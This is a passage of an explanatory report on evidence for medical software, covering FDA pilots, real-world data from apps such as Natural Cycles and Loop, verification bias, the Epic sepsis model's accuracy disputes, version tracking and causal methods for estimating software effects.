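A test on stored records measures only the software's output. If the hospital's program flags 80 of 100 ill patients but nurses have time to answer only half the alarms, about 40 of the ill patients get earlier attention. The test cannot show how many alarms nurses would answer, whether doctors would change the treatment, or whether the change would help.

For a 510(k), testing on records may be enough, because comparing accuracy is a reasonable way to show equivalence if both products give clinicians the same kind of information. Record tests also have an advantage over data from live use, because software that played no part in the patients' care cannot have altered the outcomes used to judge it. A sponsor can also compare performance between age groups or hospitals without exposing anybody to an untested product. But a claim that software reduces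 deaths needs evidence from people who used it.

### Data from software already in use

#### Natural Cycles

The Natural Cycles app uses a woman's daily temperature readings to estimate the days when she could become pregnant. The FDA granted its De Novo request in August 2018. The main clinical evidence was an analysis of 15,570 women outside the United States, aged 18 to 45, who had registered with the app in September and October 2017. The company followed them until 30 April 2018 and, according to the FDA, used pregnancy tests, emails and the app's algorithm to determine whether they were pregnant.

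The usual measure for a contraceptive is the Pearl Index, the number of pregnancies per 100 women in a year of use:

Pearl Index = 100 × pregnancies ÷ woman-years of use

For the contraceptive app Natural Cycles, the FDA announced a Pearl Index (pregnancies per 100 woman-years) of 6.5 for typical use, which includes unprotected sex on days the app marked as fertile, and 1.8 for perfect use. A Pearl Index of 6.5 corresponds to about 43 pregnancies among 1,000 women using the app for eight months. Tests on stored temperature readings could not have shown the gap between typical and perfect use, because it depends on what women do with the app's advice.

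The study had no control group, but this matters less than usual. About 85 in 100 sexually active women who use no contraception become pregnant within a year, so chance or a slightly unusual group of users could not plausibly explain a figure of 6.5. The short follow-up probably made the app look less effective, because couples who conceive easily or use a method carelessly tend to become pregnant early. A more serious weakness is that some women will have stopped using the app and ignored the emails. If a larger share of them were pregnant than of the women who stayed in contact, the true failure rate was higher.

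#### Tidepool Loop

People with type 1 diabetes wrote the original Loop app for themselves. It reads a glucose sensor and adjusts an insulin pump every few minutes, and users built it from published code without FDA authorization. Tidepool, a non-profit software developer, adapted the code into a product and submitted it to the FDA in a 510(k), K203689. The clinical evidence came from an observational study of people using the do-it-yourself version.

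The Jaeb Center for Health Research followed new Loop users for six months and published results for 558 of them in 2021. The average share of time their glucose was in the target range rose from 67% to 73%. Severe episodes of low blood sugar fell from 181 per 100 person-years in the three months before the study to 18.7 during it. The app could plausibly have caused the rise in time in range, since sensors recorded glucose both before and after. The fall in severe episodes is harder to attribute to the app alone, because participants reported those events themselves and some may have started using Loop after a period with unusually many episodes.

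The participants were also unusual. They had the skill and motivation to build their own medical software, or knew someone who did, and their average HbA1c (a measure of blood glucose over about three months) was already 6.8%, below the guideline goal of 7% for many adults. People who buy a finished product may need more help. The study covered versions that users had compiled themselves, so its results apply to Tidepool's product only to the extent that it calculates the same doses as those versions.

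Even so, it would have been hard for a conventional trial to capture everyday use of the app as well as this study did. Users slept, exercised and miscounted carbohydrates without a research nurse at hand. If the insulin controller had been dangerous in those conditions, it would probably have caused more emergencies than it did.

#### Luminopia

Luminopia shows children videos in a headset and alters the images so that the weaker eye has to work harder. The FDA first authorized it for ages 4 to 7 based on a randomized trial. In April 2025, the agency cleared it for ages 4 to 12, with a registry as a primary source of evidence. The company designed the analysis in advance and applied it to 290 registry patients in that age range. The main endpoint was the change in the weaker eye's corrected vision, with up to 72 weeks of follow-up. The company also counted adverse events such as headaches,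 eye redness and nightmares.

Each child served as their own comparison, and the lack of a control group matters more here than it did for Natural Cycles. In the earlier randomized trial, children who used Luminopia and wore glasses gained 1.8 lines on an eye chart in 12 weeks, while those who only wore glasses gained 0.8. A before-and-after comparison would have attributed all 1.8 lines to the software. The registry is better suited to the narrower question of whether older children improve roughly as much as the younger ones for whom a trial had already shown a benefit. The analysis also included only children who had used Luminopia for at least 12 weeks, which excluded those who gave up early because it did not help or gave them headaches.

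The same limit applies more strongly to the evidence for Nerivio. To support removing precautions from the device's label, its sponsor relied on a published study of 409 patients who had treated themselves with it for at least 12 consecutive months. Because the study included only people who kept using the device, it can show that people who tolerate it continue to do so, but not how many stopped because of side effects.

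### Why evidence from use is rare

Most sponsors have no users to study until the FDA authorizes their product, but each of these products already had some. Natural Cycles had customers abroad, Loop's users had built the app themselves, and Luminopia and Nerivio were already on the US market for a narrower use or with a more cautious label. A company with a new program and no foreign sales has only records to work with, which partly explains the 16-to-1 split.

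The FDA also does not routinely collect such evidence later. It can make further study a condition of premarket approval. The FDA's earlier collection describes one such study, of the Dexcom G5 glucose sensor, in which 1,110 people were to use a standard meter for six months and then the sensor for six. But software rarely goes through premarket approval. In the FDA's 2026 collection, only three cases combine evidence from before authorization with a required study afterwards, and all three involve heart valves. For 510(k) devices, the agency can order surveillance only in certain circumstances, such as when a failure would be likely to cause serious harm. It has tried two other ways to get more data from software after launch.

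### The precertification pilot, 2017–2022

The FDA announced its software precertification pilot in July 2017. It argued that its ordinary review, which Congress had designed for hardware, was poorly suited to products that change every few weeks. Under the proposal, the agency would appraise the company before the product. A company that could show sound practices in areas such as patient safety, product quality and cybersecurity would get a quicker review of its software, or no review for some lower-risk products. In exchange, it would monitor its products in use and share the results with the FDA.

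More than 100 companies applied, and the FDA chose nine: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. In its 2019 working model, the agency said it wanted data after launch on users' health, users' experience of the product, and the product's technical performance.

The plan's main difficulty was that the law requires the FDA to judge devices and has no provision for approving a company and then letting its products onto the market with little or no review. In October 2018, Senators Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith wrote to the agency to ask what authority it had for the plan. The FDA kept the pilot within existing law by testing the new process on De Novo requests, which still had to meet the normal standard.

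In its final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), the FDA concluded that it could not implement the approach under its current powers and that a new framework for such software would require a change in the law. Because few devices were available for the test, the pilot did not establish whether data from a product in use can make up for a lighter review before launch, or how quickly the FDA would act if the data showed problems.

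### The TEMPO pilot

On 5 December 2025, the FDA announced a pilot for digital health devices called Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO). It works alongside ACCESS, a scheme in which the agency that runs Medicare pays organizations to manage chronic conditions using technology and ties the payment to results, such as lower blood pressure. The FDA planned to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each of four areas: two for heart, kidney and metabolic disease, one for musculoskeletal conditions and one for behavioural health.

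A manufacturer in TEMPO can ask the FDA not to enforce certain requirements while its device is in the pilot, including authorization before sale and an investigational device exemption. In return, it collects data on how the device performs and reports them to the agency. Precertification stopped because it needed new legislation, but the FDA can decline to enforce a rule in selected cases without it. This gives companies less security, however, because the agency can decide to resume enforcement.

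TEMPO may also supply the patient outcomes that software logs lack. Under ACCESS, an organization must measure a patient's blood pressure or other result to be paid, so those data should exist. But the payments also give organizations an incentive to enrol people who are likely to improve. Someone who joins after an unusually high blood pressure reading will often have a lower one next time, even without an app. Without a comparison group, that drop would look like an effect of the device.

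The FDA began taking statements of interest on 2 January 2026, and ACCESS was due to start in July. Even a device that took part from the first month would have only about five months of results by early December 2026. That is long enough to detect a change in blood pressure but much too short to tell whether the device prevents strokes. To keep selling such a device after the pilot, a manufacturer will still need whatever authorization the law requires, and the FDA will have to decide whether the pilot's data are relevant and reliable enough to support that authorization.

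## Missing outcomes, selective use and unknown versions in data from deployed software

Records from deployed software often lack information needed for a study. Many patients never had the test that would confirm their diagnosis, and the record may not show which version of the program scored them. These gaps can distort even basic measures such as sensitivity, however large the sample.

### When an alarm decides who gets tested

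An alarm is supposed to make doctors order tests, so patients whom the software flags are much more likely to get a confirmed diagnosis than patients it doesn't flag. The resulting error is called verification bias, and it affected medical tests long before software. The simulation study *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men with a result above a threshold, such as 4 ng/ml, so they know little about how many men below it have prostate cancer.

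Suppose the hospital in the worked example runs the confirming test on all 170 flagged patients but on only 10% of the other 830. If those 83 are typical of the unflagged patients, 2 of the 83 are ill.

| | Found ill | Found healthy | Untested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 0 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 81 | 747 |

An analyst who includes only the tested patients will calculate a sensitivity of 98% (80 of 82) and a specificity of 47% (81 of 171), while the true figures are 80% and 90%.

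Health records often produce a less obvious version of the error. A patient who never had the test has no diagnosis code, so the analyst counts that patient as healthy. Sensitivity is still 98%, but specificity is now 828 out of 918, or 90%. Both figures look plausible, and nothing in the dataset shows that 18 ill patients were counted as healthy. The positive predictive value is 47% in every calculation because the hospital tested everyone it flagged. A maker can therefore report the positive predictive value from live data with some confidence, but not the sensitivity.

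### Correcting for untested patients

The usual correction takes its name from Begg and Greenes, who proposed it. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, set out the formulas, which in simpler notation are:

Sensitivity = F × f ÷ (F × f + U × u)

Specificity = U × (1 − u) ÷ (U × (1 − u) + F × (1 − f))

F and U are the numbers of flagged and unflagged patients, here 170 and 830, and f and u are the shares of tested patients in each group who were ill, here 80/170 and 2/83. The estimated numbers of ill patients are therefore F × f = 80 among the flagged and U × u = 20 among the unflagged, which gives a sensitivity of 80 out of 100 and a specificity of 810 out of 900. Weighting gives the same answer. An unflagged patient had a 10% chance of a test, so each one tested counts as ten people, while each flagged patient counts as one.

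The correction assumes that unflagged patients who were tested are as likely to be ill as those who were not. But doctors choose to test the patients who worry them. Suppose 30 of the 830 unflagged patients have a fever, and doctors test all 30 and find 12 ill. They also test 100 of the other 800 and find one ill. Pooling the two groups gives 13 ill out of 130, or 10%, which implies 83 missed patients and a sensitivity of 49%. Applying the correction to each group separately gives 12 missed patients with a fever and 8 without, and the sensitivity is 80% again. This works only if the record shows who had a fever. When a doctor orders a test because of a facial expression or a remark from the family, the analyst has no data for separating the groups.

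Arifin and Yusof's main example covers 2,688 patients who had a scan for coronary artery disease. Doctors checked the result with angiography, an invasive X-ray of the arteries, in 30% of patients with a positive scan and 3.5% of those with a negative one. Among patients who had angiography, the scan's sensitivity was 97.5% and its specificity 14.4%. Correcting for this selective testing changed the figures to 81.9% and 59.2%. A third method, which allows the chance of angiography to depend on the disease itself, gave 71.2% and 64.4%. The data are not enough to tell which of the last two results is closer to the truth, because the disease status of patients who did not have angiography is unknown.

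An analyst can at least check how much the answer depends on the assumption. Arifin and Yusof describe an extension by Zhou, in which the analyst assumes that ill patients were a given number of times more likely to get the test than healthy patients with the same result. In the hospital example, with 2 ill patients among the 83 tested, a ratio of 1 gives 80%, as before, a ratio of 2 gives 89%, and a ratio of 5 gives 95%. A sponsor who reports the range of 80% to 95% is more candid than one who reports only one end of it.

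The correction also rests on only five patients who had the disease despite a negative scan, each of whom stood for about 29 others. The 95% confidence interval for the corrected sensitivity ran from 68% to 93%. In the simulation study, the researchers concluded that such corrections are inadequate when there are few false negatives. In the hospital example, for instance, even if doctors chose the 83 patients at random, there would be about a one in eight chance that none of them was ill, and the corrected sensitivity would then be 100%.

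Verification bias greatly distorted the measured accuracy of a genetic test that surgeons use to decide whether to operate on thyroid lumps. Yang, Ashton and colleagues (2026), in *Deep-Learning Algorithm for Indeterminate Thyroid Nodules*, found that surgery had established the true diagnosis for 99% of lumps with a positive result but only 19% of those with a negative one. Correcting for this lowered the test's estimated sensitivity from 81% to 45% and raised its estimated specificity from 38% to 76%. The corrected sensitivity is probably too low, since surgeons who operated despite a negative result presumably had some other reason to suspect cancer. The true sensitivity is likely to lie between 45% and 81%.

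### Checking a random sample

A better remedy is to choose at random which unflagged patients to check, so that each patient's chance of being checked is known and does not depend on how ill they look. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to do this when the check is a clinician's review of the patient's chart. Reviewers read the charts of all flagged patients and of a simple random sample of the others, and the analyst scales up the sample to represent all unflagged patients. In simulations, this removed most of the bias that came from analysing the reviewed charts as if they were the whole group.

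Tang and colleagues also give a formula for how many charts to review. In the hospital example, reviewing a random sample of 83 unflagged patients would give a 95% interval for sensitivity of roughly 52% to 94%. Reviewing 415, half of all unflagged patients, would narrow it to about 72% to 86%. A narrow interval takes many reviews because missed patients are rare. An optional second stage directs more of the reviews to patients who scored just below the algorithm's threshold or who look risky in other ways. In simulations, this helped when the missed patients were concentrated in such groups and otherwise made little difference.

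Chart review is less likely than extra tests to need an investigational device exemption. But Tang and colleagues assume that the review always reaches the right diagnosis. That assumption fails when nobody recorded the illness, as in the Tempus ECG-AF study.

### The Epic sepsis model: what counts as ill, and from when

Even when a dataset records an outcome for every patient, the result can mislead, because someone has to decide what counts as the illness and when it began. The best-documented case is the sepsis model of Epic Systems, which supplies record software to about 41% of the US inpatient market. Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic had developed it on about 405,000 patient encounters. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates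 it throughout the stay. Epic suggested an alert threshold between 5 and 8.

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the company had counted cases as sepsis if hospitals billed them as sepsis, and had dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. They used a definition of sepsis closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and left out scores that came after a clinician had intervened.

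This evaluation found that the model missed 67% of sepsis patients. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists the model's specificity in that evaluation as 83% and its positive predictive value as 12%. At that predictive value, staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

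Singh said the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis, and that a definition based on billing codes was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. He did not say that Epic had miscalculated. In a reply reported by TechTarget, an Epic spokesperson said that clinicians often recognise septic patients themselves and that the model is meant to find the harder cases early. On that account, the fair test is how well the model performs before clinicians have noticed anything.

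Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, ran this test on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. They took the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as the sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. They then calculated the model's accuracy with three different cut-off points for the scores.

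| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the positive predictive value is about the same as the share of all stays with sepsis, so an alert was no better than picking a patient at random. The likely cause is label leakage, in which a model's inputs reveal the outcome it is meant to predict. The Epic model used treatments such as antibiotics as inputs, so its score could rise because a doctor had begun to treat sepsis. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, a sign of treatment came before the patient met the formal criteria, so the usual precaution of using only scores from before that point was not enough.

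The scoring method probably exaggerated the contrast. Kamran and colleagues judged each stay by its highest score. Patients with sepsis stayed a median of 268 hours, against 86 for the rest, so they had more chances to reach a high score, which would push up the 0.87. In the last row the advantage may reverse, because half the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of admission and many had treatment orders before that, so the model had little time to score them. This may partly explain an AUROC below 0.5, but it would be hard to explain the whole fall from 0.87 this way.

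Epic responded to this study too. A spokesperson pointed to organizations that had published on the model's positive impact on patient outcomes, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. The model could improve outcomes even with a poor AUROC, for example if its alerts make staff pay more attention to sepsis generally, but that is a separate claim, and testing it requires a comparison group.

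### Version 2 and the same questions again

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. The new version's range was 0.80 to 0.90 when counting only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. This improvement answers the most damaging criticism of the first version. False alarms remain common, with a positive predictive value between 13% and 26% at a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

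The study still has a form of verification bias. Wong and colleagues used Sepsis-3, a consensus definition that researchers apply to records by looking for a fluid culture together with antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated is therefore counted as not having it, and if the software also missed that patient, the error is not counted. The alerts were also live, so they may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that then counted as sepsis. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024), a study of the first version in two county emergency departments, had the same problem. Wong and colleagues checked whether the recorded rate of sepsis had changed after the new version arrived and found no significant difference. This is reassuring, but the check would not detect a small effect.

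A hospital can avoid the second problem by running the software silently, with its scores hidden from clinicians. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, did this with version 2 at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the Boston area. They evaluated the scores from 198,494 encounters against three definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.94 by the definition behind Medicare's quality measure, 0.89 by Sepsis-3 and 0.85 by the CDC's surveillance definition. The number of patients counted as having sepsis ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on the definition. A sponsor free to choose the definition afterwards could therefore report an AUROC up to 0.09 higher for the same software.

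The choice of patients mattered even more. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and almost none of those involved sepsis. Including them raises the AUROC because they are easy to rank below septic patients. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, who are harder to rank, the AUROC under the Sepsis-3 definition was 0.75.

The unit of counting makes a similar difference. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that version 2 had an AUROC of 0.86 when each hospital stay counted once and 0.62 when every score counted separately. The positive predictive value fell from 14.5% to about 4%. Counting each stay once suits a hospital that uses the score once to put a patient on a watch list, while counting every score is closer to what a nurse experiences when each new score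 arrives.

The formal onset time also differs from when clinicians would start treatment. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time, so an alert four hours before onset would have come three hours after they wanted to act. Clinicians may suspect sepsis sooner when reading a case description than when working on a busy ward, so seven hours is probably an overestimate.

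None of these choices has a single right answer, so the protocol should specify them and match them to the software's intended use. For a program intended to give early warning, only predictions made before the first sign of treatment should count. Reporting results under several definitions also helps, because it shows whether accuracy depends heavily on the definition, which would make the program hard to compare with anything else.

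### Hospitals, clinicians and patients who opt out

Data from deployed software cover only the places and people that use it, and users differ from non-users. For example, Patel and colleagues report that the AUROC of the first version of the sepsis model ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals in one network. It was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals with the most sepsis, where about 12% of patients had it, and 0.72 at the two with the least. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, possibly because sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick people.

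If the three hospitals with the least sepsis had been the only buyers, the software's average AUROC would have been 0.70, compared with 0.65 across all nine. The bias could as easily make a program look worse than it is, if large specialist hospitals adopt it first. An analyst can reweight the results so that each type of hospital counts in proportion to its share of the intended patients, but only for types that appear in the data. The four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues had all adjusted version 2 to their own patients before using it, so their results do not show how the model performs without that adjustment.

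Clinicians opt out as well. Suppose the hospital's 1,000 patients are on two wards of 500, each with 50 ill patients, and the program catches 40 of them on each ward. It also raises 20 false alarms on the first ward and 70 on the second, where patients have more complicated conditions. Staff on the second ward get tired of the false alarms and switch the alarm off. The logs then contain only the first ward, and the positive predictive value rises from 47% to 67% only because the patients for whom the software worked worst are missing. To prevent this, the hospital can keep the program running silently where staff have switched off the alarm and continue to store its scores.

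Software can also leave out patients by design. On the developer's advice, Wong and colleagues excluded version 2's scores from the first hour of a visit if a blood count was not yet available. This removed 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because those patients became septic before they had a usable score. At Michigan, where the share was 30%, a sensitivity of 60% among scored patients amounts to about 42% among all patients with sepsis. Doctors may well have spotted many of the excluded patients without help, since they arrived already very ill, but a hospital that expects the software to catch 60% of its sepsis cases would be expecting too much.

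In data from apps, outcomes are usually missing because people stop using the app. Luminopia's registry analysis and the Nerivio study both left out patients who gave up within about three months. Suppose 1,000 people start using a blood pressure app, 400 stop recording, and 360 of the remaining 600 reach their target. The app's maker could report a success rate of 60%, but the rate among all 1,000 would be 36% if everyone who left had failed and 76% if they had all succeeded. People who see no benefit have less reason to continue, so the true rate is probably in the lower part of that range. As with untested patients, an analyst can weight each remaining user by the inverse of their estimated chance of staying, but must assume that people who left resemble those who stayed with similar recorded characteristics.

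Preventing missing outcomes is easier than correcting for them. The FDA recommends that a protocol define when a patient starts, continues and stops using a device. A sponsor that counts everyone who started using the device can then look for missing outcomes in sources such as clinic records or insurance claims, which do not depend on the patient opening the app.

### Which version produced the output

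Health records often store a score without the version number of the software that produced it. The FDA's system of unique device identifiers addresses this only in part. Each code has a fixed device identifier and a production identifier, which holds details that vary between units, such as a lot or serial number. For stand-alone software that users download, the FDA's labelling rules put the version number in the production identifier. The program must also display the full code at start-up or through a menu command.

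The FDA's advice on real-world data asks sponsors to record the device identifier, but this may not distinguish one software release from another. Under the identification rules, the maker sets the limits within which products count as the same version or model. Two releases that score the same patient differently may therefore share a device identifier and differ only in the production identifier, the other part of the unique device identifier. A sponsor should record both parts. For devices exempt from the identifier rules, the FDA asks sponsors to give the version in the protocol. Software that falls outside the legal definition of a device needs no identifier.

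Hospitals also lack a clear reason to copy a program's identifier from a start-up screen into the record of each patient it scored, whereas they have good reason to record an implant's identifier, because the implant stays in a particular patient's body.

Even a correct version number does not record how a hospital set up the software. Hospitals choose their own alert thresholds, and Michigan chose 6 for the first version of the sepsis model. For version 2, the threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. At those thresholds, a score of 20 would set off an alert at Michigan but not at Emory. At Mass General Brigham, staff matched the model's inputs to local equivalents and trained it on about 250,000 of the group's own encounters. "Version 2" therefore refers to a method for building a model more than to a single product, and no identifier records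 what each hospital built.

Mixing versions tends to produce an average that describes none of them. Suppose an update lowers the sensitivity of the hospital's program from 80% to 50%, and a quarter of the patients in a dataset had the new version. The pooled sensitivity is 72.5%, which could be mistaken for a small decline. Mixing versions can also hide an improvement or credit it to an old version.

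Versions can overlap for years. Dutta and colleagues report that 125 organizations were using version 1 of the sepsis model and 78 were using version 2 in May 2025. At the four systems that Wong and colleagues studied, version 1 kept producing scores in the background after version 2 took over the alerts, so the records from that period contain scores from both.

If the software version is missing, an analyst can often infer it from the date on which each hospital installed an update. This fails when wards switch at different times or a hospital returns to an earlier release. If the software is locked, the maker can also run the stored inputs through each candidate version to see which one reproduces the recorded score, provided that nobody has since corrected the inputs. To do the same for software that trains itself continuously, the maker would need a saved copy of the model from each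 moment of use. It is much easier for the program to record its version, threshold and local settings alongside each score it produces.

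## Separating the software's effect from other causes

A hospital that knows who was ill, when each illness began and which version of the program produced each score can measure how accurate the program is, but it still can't tell whether the program helped any patient.

Measuring the software's effect means comparing what happened to patients with what would have happened to them without it. Nobody can observe that second outcome, so researchers use other patients, or the same patients at another time, for comparison. Most of the difficulty comes from other differences between the groups or periods being compared.

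### How a useless response can appear to save lives

Confounding is the distortion that arises when a third factor influences both the use of the software and the outcome. It made the program look worse in the earlier comparison of wards, but it can also make a useless response look good. Suppose the hospital collects the records of 1,000 ill patients whom its program flagged. Half have a mild illness that kills 5% of them, and half have a severe one that kills 25%, regardless of how staff respond to the alarm. Clinicians respond promptly to 80% of the mild cases but only 40% of the severe ones, perhaps because the severe cases are on busier wards or have other conditions that obscure the illness.

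| | Prompt response | Deaths | Late or no response | Deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mild | 400 | 20 (5%) | 100 | 5 (5%) |
| Severe | 200 | 50 (25%) | 300 | 75 (25%) |
| All | 600 | 70 (11.7%) | 400 | 80 (20%) |

A maker who looked only at the bottom row could report that prompt response to its alarm cut deaths from 20% to 11.7%, although the response had no effect. Within each severity group, patients died at the same rate whether or not they got a prompt response. The totals differ because two-thirds of the patients who got a prompt response were mild cases, compared with a quarter of the others.

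Comparing within severity groups works here because the record shows exactly who was severely ill. If it wrongly listed 100 of the severe patients as mild, an analyst who adjusted for recorded severity would get death rates of 14.1% and 17.5%, leaving a false benefit of 3.4 percentage points.

### Adjusting for differences between patients

Real patients differ in dozens of ways, too many for a table. A propensity score reduces these differences to one number, here the estimated probability of a prompt response, which is 0.8 for the mild patients and 0.4 for the severe ones. The analyst can match patients with similar scores, or weight each patient by the inverse of the probability of the response they received. With weighting, each mild patient with a prompt response counts as 1.25 people and each severe one as 2.5. The groups with and without a prompt response then each represent 500 mild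 and 500 severe patients, and both have a death rate of 15%.

The method assumes that the record contains every important factor that affects both the response and the outcome, and that every kind of patient had some chance of receiving either response. The first assumption is hard to meet because clinicians may act for reasons the record omits. For example, a doctor may hurry because of how a patient looks.

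The second assumption fails if the analyst compares flagged patients with unflagged ones, because a locked program flags either all or none of the patients with identical inputs. Adjusting for those inputs leaves no unflagged patients to compare with the flagged ones. Analysts can use propensity scores to compare hospitals or clinicians that use the software with those that don't, or prompt responses with late ones, but not to isolate the effect of being flagged.

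An alarm threshold can make it possible to compare similar patients with and without an alarm. If the program raises an alarm at a risk of 20%, patients at 19% and 21% are nearly alike, and a sudden difference in their outcomes probably comes from the alarm. An October 2026 scoping review, *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, describes a study by Gallo and colleagues that used this design for an alert about deteriorating patients and estimated that the alert reduced escalation of care near the threshold. The design assumes that nothing else changes at the same score. It shows the effect only for borderline patients, who may benefit least, and it is harder to apply when scores update hourly, because a patient at 19% now may be at 21% an hour later.

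### Comparing with other places and earlier times

If every patient in a study got the software, the comparison group has to come from outside the study. The FDA accepts such external controls in principle, and one of its approvals described earlier relied on registry patients who had received another device. *Real‐World Data and Real‐World Evidence in Regulatory Decision Making*, a summary of a report by the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences, explains that sponsors use external controls especially for serious and rare diseases, where a trial is not feasible or randomization would be unethical, circumstances that apply to few hospital alarms.

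Historical controls, patients from before the software arrived, suit software better in one respect, because the hospital can run the program on last year's records and find the patients it would have flagged. Both groups then meet the same criterion, whereas comparing this year's flagged patients with last year's diagnosed ones would compare two different kinds of patients. However, rerunning the program cannot correct for changes in care. The FDA suggests that sponsors draw a timeline of the study and mark any change in standard treatment or in the device's availability, which at least makes the problem visible.

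Before-and-after comparisons also make it hard to separate the software's effect from other causes. Hospitals often install a sepsis alarm as part of a wider campaign that includes new training and a new protocol. They may start the campaign after an unusually bad year, and deaths would probably have fallen anyway. An alarm can also lead doctors to diagnose milder cases, which lowers the death rate among diagnosed patients without saving anyone. Counting deaths among all admitted patients avoids this last problem.

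Researchers can improve the design by adding wards that never got the alarm. Suppose the death rate among ill patients falls from 18% to 15% on wards with the alarm and from 17% to 15% on wards without it. Comparing only the alarm wards before and after gives an estimated effect of three percentage points. A difference-in-differences analysis subtracts the two-point fall on the other wards, which leaves one point. It assumes that without the alarm both groups of wards would have changed by the same amount.

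The correction can matter a lot. In a study by Verma and colleagues, also covered by the scoping review, deaths fell after a hospital introduced its tool, but once the researchers allowed for changes in comparison units, the estimate became imprecise and was consistent with no effect. The comparison units may have been too few or too different to give a clear answer, so the result doesn't show that the tool failed.

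In a staggered roll-out, wards start using the software at different times, and those still waiting serve as controls for those that have started. If managers choose the order, the most enthusiastic wards tend to go first, and enthusiasm is a confounder. Staff who move between wards may also bring habits they learned from the software to wards that don't have it yet. If the maker fixes faults during the roll-out, later wards get a different version from earlier ones. The analysis can also be biased if it uses early wards as controls for later ones while the early wards are still getting better at using the software.

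### Using patients as their own controls

In a self-controlled study, researchers compare the same person's outcomes with and without the device. Luminopia's registry analysis and the observational study of the insulin-dosing app Loop both used this design. It removes the influence of anything that stays constant, such as a person's sex, genes or long-standing habits, even if nobody has recorded it.

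Comparing patients with themselves does not account for factors that change over time. Someone who downloads a blood pressure app may also have just decided to eat better, which could explain a later improvement. The design also cannot be used to study deaths, because the same person's death cannot be compared with and without the software. If a learning system adapts to its user, the software in the sixth month differs from the software in the first, and the analyst cannot easily separate that change from changes in the patient.

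### Imitating a trial that nobody ran

Target trial emulation is a way to plan an analysis more than a way to carry one out. Researchers write the protocol of the randomized trial they would ideally run, including who could enter, which courses of action it would compare and when follow-up would start. They then imitate each part with existing data.

Its main benefit is getting the timing right. Suppose that 20 of the hospital's flagged patients die within three hours, before anyone has responded. An analyst who sorts patients by whether a response came within three hours will put all 20 deaths in the late group, even if a nurse was on the way. The FDA's guidance addresses part of this problem by asking sponsors to set an index date, when use of the device starts, and to place the comparison group's index date at a similar point in the disease. One way to handle the early deaths is to start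 counting at three hours and include only patients still alive then.

Writing the protocol also requires choosing between two questions that marketing tends to blur. A trial that randomized wards to see the alarms or not would measure what the hospital gains from buying the program, while one that randomized patients to a prompt or late response would measure the value of speed once an alarm has sounded. Routine data from a single hospital using the program can imitate only the second trial. According to *Target trial emulation*, an article on using registries in this way, unmeasured confounding, missing data and misclassification can still bias the results, and the approach complements randomized trials without replacing them.

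### Looking for a confounder that nobody recorded

The causal diagram that the FDA asks for may include a confounder that the data don't record. Researchers have two common ways to judge how much it could bias the results.

The first check is a negative control, a comparison where the software cannot have had any effect. Sepsis alarms, for example, shouldn't prevent falls. If wards that respond promptly to the alarm also have fewer falls, they are probably better staffed, and better staffing could explain their lower death rate too. If the hospital first ran the software silently, that period provides a particularly good negative control, because staff who went to a patient within three hours of a hidden alarm can't have been responding to it. If those patients also died less often than patients seen later, by about the same margin as after real alarms, the lower death rate can't be attributed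 to the alarm. Finding no difference in a negative control is weaker evidence, because the confounder that matters may not affect that control.

The second is the E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed in 2017. It is the smallest risk ratio that an unmeasured confounder would need to have with both the use of the software and the outcome, beyond the factors already adjusted for, to explain away the whole result. If RR is the larger death rate divided by the smaller:

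E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

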